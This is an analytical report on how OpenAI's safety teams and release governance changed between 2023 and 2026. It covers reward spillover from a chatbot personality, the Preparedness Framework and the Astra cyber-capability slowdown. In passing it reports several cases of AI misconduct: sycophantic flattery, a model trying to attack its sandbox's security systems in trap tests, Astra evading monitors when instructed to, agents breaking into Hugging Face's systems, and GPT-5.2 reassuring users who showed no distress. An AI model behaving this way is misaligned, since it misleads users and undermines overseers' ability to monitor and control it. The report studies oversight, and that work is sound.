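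Nobody found this very alarming until mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, about four months later. This time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made them about 78 times as common per reply there as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with those words.

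That reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy character. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning made the model use the words more often, some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on those examples made the words more frequent still. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex to limit mentions of goblins.

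The goblins were mostly harmless, but the way they spread matters for sycophancy. If a reward used to train a personality behind 2.5% of replies can change the other replies, then training an especially warm or agreeable personality might also make the default more agreeable. That would be much harder to spot, because an investigator can't count flattery by searching for a word, as they can with goblins.

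Tracing the habit required access to training outputs, rewards and example data, so the merger should have made this kind of investigation easier. But OpenAI does not say which team wrote the faulty reward or which team found it, and the first warning came from a safety researcher.

### The model policy team

The merger left out another team whose work affected how ChatGPT talks to people. Andrea Vallone founded Model Policy, a research team in Safety Systems, and led OpenAI's work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Broadly, Vallone's team worked on how to reply safely to users who may be at risk, while Jang's Model Behavior team shaped ChatGPT's general manner. The two subjects overlap because a chatbot that agrees with everything will also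 agree with a user's delusions.

The work was urgent by autumn 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* cites company data showing that more than a million users a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide were suing OpenAI, which had admitted that its safeguards became less reliable in long conversations.

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August on difficult conversations. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% when users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% when they showed unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The gains are this large partly because OpenAI based the tests on cases that its existing models handled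 badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reportedly told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The people training ChatGPT therefore had to make it both safer for users in distress and more appealing to everyone else.

Vallone left OpenAI at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike, the former co-leader of Superalignment. OpenAI had already added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before a launch, so that work would continue with later models regardless of who led the team.

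Results since then have been uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model released in November 2025, did slightly worse on mental health than the October version but better than the August one. In March 2026, OpenAI published mental health results from a newer set of tests, on which GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.832, GPT-5.2 Instant scored a perfect 1.000 and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.985.

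Users still found GPT-5.2 insufferable. It told people to take a breath and assured them they were not broken, often when nothing suggested they were upset. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 Instant to make fewer assumptions about how users feel, and that the company acknowledged such problems are unlikely to show up in benchmarks. Testing only for unsafe answers would not catch a model that reassures people who don't need it. That takes either a separate test or people who talk to the model at length before launch, as Jang's team used to do.

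Some protections for vulnerable users have also moved into post-training, at least technically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company built new safeguards for users under 18, including limits on emotional reliance, into post-training so that the model would apply them more consistently.

### Scores before and after the merger

OpenAI has published scores for models from both sides of the merger on two kinds of test. On all of them, higher is better.

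| Test | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Following the Model Spec, fast models | GPT-5 Instant: 82% | GPT-5.3 Instant: 84% |
| Following the Model Spec, reasoning models | GPT-5 Thinking: 89% | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 87% |
| Mental health | GPT-5 Instant, 15 August 2025: 27.3% | 3 October 2025: 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5 Instant, 15 August 2025: 50.7% | 3 October 2025: 97.6% |

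The Model Spec scores barely changed. A two-percentage-point difference is about 12 of the 596 prompts, which could easily be chance. The larger gains came with GPT-5, which was too early for the merger to have affected it. Its fast and reasoning versions scored about 10 points higher than their predecessors, GPT-4o and o3, in the test by Guo and Wolfe, though newer rules explain part of the gap. The test also uses only simple, everyday text conversations, so it cannot measure progress on the agents that the Personality team now works on.

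The mental health scores improved a great deal, but they are weak evidence of the merger's effect. The October update came within weeks of the merger, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to its work with outside experts, in a field where Vallone's team led the research. The GPT-5 sycophancy figures are a baseline from before the merger, but later figures would be hard to compare with them. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra system card that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because it keeps changing its policies, graders and datasets.

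None of these numbers can isolate the effect of the reorganisation. OpenAI changed its models, data, tests and managers over the same months, and there is no version of ChatGPT made with a separate behaviour team over that period to compare against. User complaints can't isolate the effect either. Users found GPT-5 cold, GPT-5.1 overfamiliar and GPT-5.2 patronising, but they had also found GPT-4o absurdly flattering when the team was still independent. A record of how often behaviour researchers have warned about a model before launch since August 2025, and how their managers responded, would be more informative. OpenAI has not published one, and the best-documented warning is still the one about HH.

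## Could any of these teams hold up a release?

The Model Behavior team had doubts about HH and OpenAI launched it anyway, so in April 2025 the team could object to a release but not stop one. There is no evidence that AGI Readiness or Mission Alignment could have stopped one either.

### Four kinds of influence

A team can influence a release by advising the people in charge, working on the model, reviewing whether it is fit to launch, or deciding whether to launch it. Only the decision-maker has the authority to hold up a release. A reviewer has nearly the same power if the company's rules forbid a launch without the reviewer's approval. An adviser the chief executive trusts may have more influence than a reviewer he can ignore. Superalignment depended on Sutskever for its compute, which suggests that personal standing has mattered a lot at OpenAI.

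AGI Readiness mostly advised. Brundage gave his views to OpenAI's executives and board, and his policy teams had earlier worked directly on releases through system cards and red teaming. They also had a small part in reviews, because OpenAI's 2023 rules had Preparedness collect recommended safeguards from them. They could therefore propose a condition for a launch, but other people wrote the report and acted on it. Nobody has publicly described a model that OpenAI delayed on Brundage's advice.

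Mission Alignment also had an advisory role, and it had no known part in testing models. Its leader, Achiam, reported directly to Altman, who makes the final decision among OpenAI's executives on the riskiest releases, so Achiam had better access to him than many reviewers did. It isn't public whether he ever used that access to argue against a launch.

Model Behavior both shaped the models' behaviour and reviewed it. Its vibe check was a real review, but a bad result did not oblige anyone to delay a release. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour before every launch. This could have given the team a veto if OpenAI had assigned it the approval, but there is no public sign that it did.

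### The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework

Formal authority to hold up a release is clearest for the most extreme risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 rules on 15 April 2025, covers harm that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

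| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
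| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be enough for Critical capability, so the rule for all three capabilities was to "halt further development" until it had.

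### From a test result to a decision

The Framework divides the work as follows.

1. Staff run automated tests on each model that might reach a new threshold. They use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is thin, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study.
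3. For a model that has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work and what risk remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones or a more limited launch.
5. OpenAI's leadership, which means the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
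6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The 2023 version assigned the testing to the Preparedness team, while the 2025 version doesn't specify a team. In August 2026 OpenAI disputed a report that it had disbanded Preparedness, telling The Next Web that its research leaders for the three capabilities all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

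The Safety Advisory Group can advise against a release but cannot veto it. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and its chair, and can make decisions without it. The Framework says the group cannot "filibuster" and asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Still, a chief executive who launched a model against the group's advice would have to expect his staff to find out, because OpenAI undertakes to record the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

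OpenAI may also lower its own safety requirements if a rival releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

None of this would have helped the Model Behavior team in April 2025. Nine days before it began releasing HH, OpenAI published the new Framework, in which it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to the Model Spec, its usage policies and its misuse investigations. Flattery fit the Framework's definition of severe harm even less than persuasion did, so nobody had to bring the team's doubts to the Safety Advisory Group. A biologist or security researcher with a comparable worry would have had a formal route to the chief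 executive and the board.

### Who runs the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI reorganized its safety governance shortly before it published the new Framework. A spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company had put all of it under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for two months, and her job included deciding which safeguards the group thought a model needed. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness a few weeks earlier to work on healthcare, and several teams now shared the preparedness work, including the testing that the group relied on.

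Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. Agarwal's first year would have ended in early 2026. OpenAI did not name the chair or any other member in its posts about the August 2026 slowdown, the group's most important known case. Rotation may bring in fresh views, as OpenAI intends, but it also makes the chair depend on the executives for reappointment or for the next job in the company.

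### What the board's committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee at first only advised the board, and Altman was a member. In September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman left the committee, so he no longer helped oversee his own decisions. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

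OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. The agreements kept the committee within the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and confirmed that it could halt a release by the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. This separates the committee somewhat from the business whose products it might delay.

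Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had received OpenAI's subpoena, told Fortune (2025) that some of the commitments "could be a really big deal if the board members take them seriously". He was cautiously optimistic, especially if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Without staff, a committee of outside directors depends on the managers it oversees for information. Under the 2023 rules, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group sent its reports to the executives and the board at the same time. The 2025 rules give the committee "visibility into processes" and let it require reports, which is weaker if the directors don't know what to ask for.

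Under the Framework, Altman can launch a model unless the board steps in. Some press reports make the committee sound more involved. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site drawing on TechCrunch, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, which is true only in the sense that the board can overrule Altman. According to the same article, Kolter had not commented publicly on the year's safety incidents. There is no public record of his committee delaying a launch, but it may have won changes in private, or managers may have fixed problems because they expected it to object.

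Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the committee on 9 September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a full member of the nonprofit's board but only a non-voting observer on the company's. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can say little about the committee by that standard, because they cannot see what it asks for or whether it gets it.

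Even less is public about a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, addressed their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the council, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee. They wrote that all three bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They did not explain who sits on the council or what it can do, because their recipients already knew the council. The April 2025 Framework gives it no role. Its name resembles that of the Mission Alignment team, but nothing public connects the two, and there is no basis for assuming that the council can stop a release.

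### The slowdown of August 2026

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical capability in August 2026. On the evening of 6 August it concluded from tests of Astra, an unreleased model, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring for risky actions in every use of Astra as an agent.

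Other pauses were a response to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links this pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra was not involved. The slowdown was therefore partly a reaction to an accident and can't all be credited to the Framework.

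On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI added that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other Astra workloads were waiting for secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into them first. The largest run restarted on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

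The evidence for that finding was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.

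The Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI continued some of the work throughout. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the requirement less strictly, as one to slow down. One could argue that the rule did not yet apply, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding, or that the controls OpenAI announced on 7 August were the missing standard. Both readings are reasonable, but they depend on OpenAI writing the standard while it was already working with the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the Framework before any model got that far, but in August 2026 it was still promising the update.

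OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would let reviewers object much earlier than they can at a launch review.

The slowdown ended when OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. The company initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but its posts don't include the original launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

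OpenAI also hasn't named the person who made the decision, as The Next Web pointed out, and uses only "we" in its posts. Under the Framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation and Altman or his designee should have decided. OpenAI probably followed this process, because it wrote on 1 September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the test the group applies. It is unknown whether the group first recommended something stricter or whether Kolter's committee intervened.

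The decision to release required judgement. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where attackers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps to test whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try. Monitoring was one of the three main safeguards OpenAI described in August. Someone had to accept the remaining risk, and the Framework gives that job to the chief executive or his designee.

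OpenAI gave ordinary staff some power to stop work. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also made Astra pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally. Under the 30-minute rule, doubt is enough to stop the work, although it was not enough to delay HH. However, the rule covers only a single training or testing job, and OpenAI has not announced anything similar for a team that thinks a finished model is too eager to please.

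## Did OpenAI's main safety teams go the same way?

The three teams were small, and none of them was responsible for alignment research or for testing whether models could cause a catastrophe. The groups that did that work also went through upheavals. In July 2026 OpenAI put all its safety teams under a research executive who was already the head of alignment, and a few weeks later Preparedness lost its leader. But the company kept testing its models and doing alignment research throughout, whereas outsiders can trace little of what AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment left behind.

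### The July 2026 reorganisation

Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told colleagues in the second week of July that he was leaving, according to Zeff (2026) in Wired's *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. Zeff also reported on a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under her. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, OpenAI had newly created Glaese's title and was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

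Heidecke joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and took over Safety Systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left. He worked on alignment, the tests for dangerous capabilities, and a training method called rule-based rewards, which rewards a model's answers for following written rules.

Chen had moved the Model Behavior team into post-training 11 months earlier to bring it closer to model development, and he applied similar reasoning to safety as a whole. In the memo, he said that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had become much shorter, and that the company had more trouble coordinating its safety work than ever. Handing a model between departments takes time, which matters more on a tight schedule. For example, a two-week wait for another team's tests would take up a third of a six-week cycle but only a small part of a six-month one.

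In a statement to Zeff, Chen added that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The argument from speed depends on a fixed schedule, but OpenAI sets its own release dates. It could also have solved the problem by allowing more time, as it did with Astra a month later. The pressure wasn't new, either. In April 2025, Obsolete mentioned a new Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, a description that a company spokesperson called unfair.

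The argument for an earlier role is stronger, because much of what OpenAI paused in August 2026 was research and training, which a team that sees a model only just before launch could not have influenced. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web.

The July change may have been smaller than the headlines suggested, because the safety teams seem to have reported to Chen already. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post relaying a report in The Information, says that by spring 2026 safety reported to Chen and security reported to Greg Brockman, the company's president. The blog is a weak source, since its criticism of the earlier change apparently confuses a chief research officer with a chief risk officer (both CRO), but its account fits the July memo.

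If this is right, responsibility for safety passed from Altman to Chen in the spring and from Chen to Glaese in the summer, and each change moved the head of Safety Systems further from the chief executive in the reporting line. Policy work has also moved a step away from Altman, since Ball's team now reports to Kwon.

Zeff did not report why Heidecke left. Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence for the suspicion that OpenAI was trimming its safety procedures to release products faster. Its more generous explanation was that AI is an immature industry, and the points where a company needs safety checks may keep changing. But OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6 and acknowledged that it showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

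By 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim". OpenAI does not appear to have formally announced a permanent appointment by early December.

### Five arrangements for Preparedness in three years

Preparedness originally had a stronger formal position than any of the three small teams. OpenAI's 2023 rules for catastrophic risk gave it specific duties, so the company could hardly close the team without rewriting the rules. The new rules of April 2025 removed that protection.

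Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to another role in its research organisation, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His new role focused on AI reasoning. The move came days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. That is one anonymous opinion, but Superalignment's members described a similar dependence on Sutskever.

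Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Mądry, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, ran the team day to day. OpenAI did not announce Mądry's move. It also did not announce Candela's departure in the spring of 2025, which became known when he posted about his new job on LinkedIn.

| Period | Who led Preparedness | What happened at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | Moved to research on AI reasoning |
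| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Moved to healthcare |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | No publicly known head; several teams shared the work | OpenAI hired a new head |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Moved to research on recursive self-improvement |
| From August 2026 | Separate leaders for each risk, under Saachi Jain | No later change known |

After Candela left, the post of head of Preparedness stayed empty until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. He was still in the job when Heidecke left, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. OpenAI had therefore already spread Preparedness work over several teams once, but it kept the name and eventually filled the post again.

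### The dispute over whether the team still exists

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI divided the team's work among existing groups, with separate groups responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The report attracted particular attention because it came soon after the Hugging Face incident.

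OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Engadget and The Next Web. The spokesperson added that the research leaders for the three capabilities OpenAI tracks all reported to Jain.

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change to the team. It gave no source for this, so the correction may simply repeat OpenAI's position. The Next Web instead added the denial above its article, admitted that it should have asked for comment first, and left the original text unchanged. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

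Both sides agree on much of the arrangement. Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness and now studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Senior staff divide responsibility for catastrophic risks by subject. OpenAI says Jain oversees them, and nobody has disputed this.

Accounts differ on whether these people still form a team and whether this division of work was new. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI moved responsibilities from a single team to people in other teams. According to Engadget's corrected article, the team lost its leader and nothing else changed. OpenAI has publicly named Jain but not the three research leaders, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether those leaders belong to one group or three.

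Brockman's comments make the company's position less clear. According to CTech, he defended the restructuring by saying that it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", which suggests that more than one person's job changed. But he may have meant the July reorganisation as a whole, which would not contradict the spokesperson.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dissolved Preparedness, as it had dissolved AGI Readiness. OpenAI says the team survived, in which case it lost its fourth leadership arrangement since 2023. Under either account, somebody still has to do the testing, because OpenAI's own rules require reports on any model that might reach a dangerous new level of capability, whereas no rule required anyone to continue Brundage's policy research.

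Outsiders can see that Preparedness no longer has a dedicated leader. This could matter when risks combine. A model that is good at both AI research and hacking might be more dangerous than either set of tests suggests, so someone has to look at the results together. Scandinaro could make that his main concern, while Jain has to fit it in alongside the rest of the company's safety work. The Safety Advisory Group should also see the results for all three subjects, so Jain is not the only one who could notice such a combination.

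OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra's cyber capability under the new arrangement, about a week after the reported closure. Some of the testing probably began while Scandinaro was still in charge, so this is weak evidence that the new arrangement works well. But it shows that, without a head of Preparedness, OpenAI could still reach an inconvenient finding and slow down because of it.

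### How unusual were the departures?

Safety Systems continued after losing first Weng and then Heidecke, but the teams under Leike, Brundage and Achiam closed at about the time their leaders left or changed jobs. Gizmodo compared leading safety work at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. Its list of people who had left runs from Leike and Brundage through Andrea Vallone to Achiam and Heidecke. The comparison is fair about the turnover, but the list doesn't separate the leaders whose teams closed from those whose teams continued.

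Two others left in the summer of 2026. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, though it isn't clear whether she was still chair by then. The Financial Times reported in August that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left. She had joined the previous August and stayed for less than a year. There is no public sign of a successor, or that OpenAI closed an ethics team when she left, so her exit is weaker evidence about how the company organises safety than some headlines implied.

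OpenAI was losing executives across the business. The Next Web cites Business Insider's count of 12 departures in 2026 by mid-August, including Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer. One of Axios' sources described the exits as a long-overdue removal of weak leaders, though the source was speaking about the company's leadership in general. A safety leader's departure was therefore not necessarily a protest about safety.

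Turnover can still do harm in safety work, even if it is high everywhere. A new sales chief can learn fairly quickly from the revenue figures whether something is wrong, but a new head of safety has to judge events that have not happened yet, and depends much more on knowing which earlier warnings the company ignored and what it promised afterwards. Each change of leader makes this history harder to learn. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that even inside OpenAI it was hard to find out what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, and who was responsible for them.

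### Alignment research

In the summer of 2024, alignment research looked at least as vulnerable as the policy and behaviour teams. OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment in May, and John Schulman, who had taken over its work, left for Anthropic in August. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that safety staff were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures.

Two years later OpenAI still had alignment staff and a head of alignment, Glaese, and it had put her in charge of all its other safety teams. The common description of the July 2026 change as research absorbing safety is therefore too simple. Glaese does have the conflict of interest that critics worry about, because she is responsible for both research progress and caution. But she already led alignment, and Safety Systems was assigned to her rather than to an executive responsible for sales or products.

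The work has survived, but there is no public headcount for 2026 to compare with Kokotajlo's from 2024, so we can't tell whether it has grown. Axios cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation during the summer.

The best public description of OpenAI's recent alignment work comes from an open letter by Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who outlined their jobs there after OpenAI fired them in the autumn of 2026. Korbak had joined to study chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people or other AI systems can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He was trying to find out why such detection had become harder with models of Astra's generation. Balesni also worked on monitorability, as well as on alignment tests and how misalignment arises.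 Both helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's September guidelines for training frontier models cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complications that developers do not foresee.

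Wang first came to OpenAI in 2019 as an intern on the policy research team, whose work later became AGI Readiness. She led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Her programme dealt with what a company should have to show before it goes further, which was one of Brundage's old questions. So at least some of the policy team's concerns were taken up in technical safety work after AGI Readiness closed, though no single team inherited them.

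OpenAI also publishes regularly under the heading of safety, but these publications are a poor measure of how alignment research is doing. The autumn entries on its *Safety* news page include new protections for teenagers on 30 October and Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, on 9 November. These may be useful, but neither is primarily research into making models pursue what people intend. The page also lists a new cybersecurity model.

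### The dismissals of autumn 2026

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni around the end of September, within days of publishing its guidelines on safety cases. It removed some of the people doing alignment work but continued the work itself, which was nearly the reverse of what happened to AGI Readiness.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues deny leaking information to The Information about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They say Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside organisations as part of their jobs, under policies that OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation. According to the letter, Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's email, and she reported it within minutes. They also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI had raised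 with them.

A letter from people who have just lost their jobs can't establish whether the company had good grounds for firing them. It is stronger evidence of the effect on remaining staff, since it describes rules that were unclear even to people working on a major investigation. If researchers don't know which conversations with outsiders could get them fired, many will talk to outsiders less.

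Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of calling for slower AI development while allegedly firing the people hired to keep the public safe. The word "whistleblowers" does not fit the three researchers' own account. They say they leaked nothing and believed that senior colleagues supported their work. They were also not isolated at OpenAI. They credit Wang with coining "pacing" as a term for slowing development to a safer speed, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI used "pacing" in the title of its August announcement about the Astra slowdown.

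Days later David Robinson, another member of the safety staff, resigned. Robinson, who had led the safety team's transparency work, wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Trial and error works when a company can survive its mistakes and correct them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery, but it is much less suitable for the kinds of harm that Preparedness was set up to prevent. OpenAI had also pointed to the nuclear industry in its guidelines the week before, but as a standard it hoped to approach over time.

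### Outside researchers and assessors

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, the AI evaluator for which Korbak had been the technical contact. They reminded the company that Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have.

OpenAI continued the partnership. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The other three are Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to understand what AI models do. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, discussions with employees and how disputes are settled. The assessors publish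 their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

OpenAI had already launched a Safety Fellowship in April for external researchers to do independent safety and alignment research. The fellows do this research, while the assessors check OpenAI's own work. Unlike Jain's staff, the assessors do not report to Glaese or depend on OpenAI for promotions. However, OpenAI must agree to what they examine, and the first phase is a pilot.

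## Why did these teams not last?

OpenAI kept some of its safety teams. Safety Systems has had three heads since 2024, and alignment research continued after Superalignment closed. A good explanation therefore has to show why some teams survived and others closed. The table compares the three small teams with Superalignment and Preparedness.

| Team | Start | End | Lifetime | Size | Leader | Where the work went | Reason OpenAI gave |
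|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | About 25 at the end | Sutskever and Leike resigned | Research division, under Schulman | Deeper integration across research |
| AGI Readiness | Unknown | October 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Brundage resigned | Chief economist, Mission Alignment, other teams | None |
| Model Behavior | Unknown | August 2025 | Unknown | About 14 | Jang moved to OAI Labs | Post-training | Closer to core model development |
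| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months | 6 or 7 | Achiam became chief futurist, then resigned | "Similar" roles that OpenAI did not name | Routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Disputed: July 2026, or still running | 33 months if it closed | Unknown | Scandinaro moved to research on self-improvement | Separate leaders for each risk, under Jain | OpenAI denies closing it; Brockman cited deeper integration |

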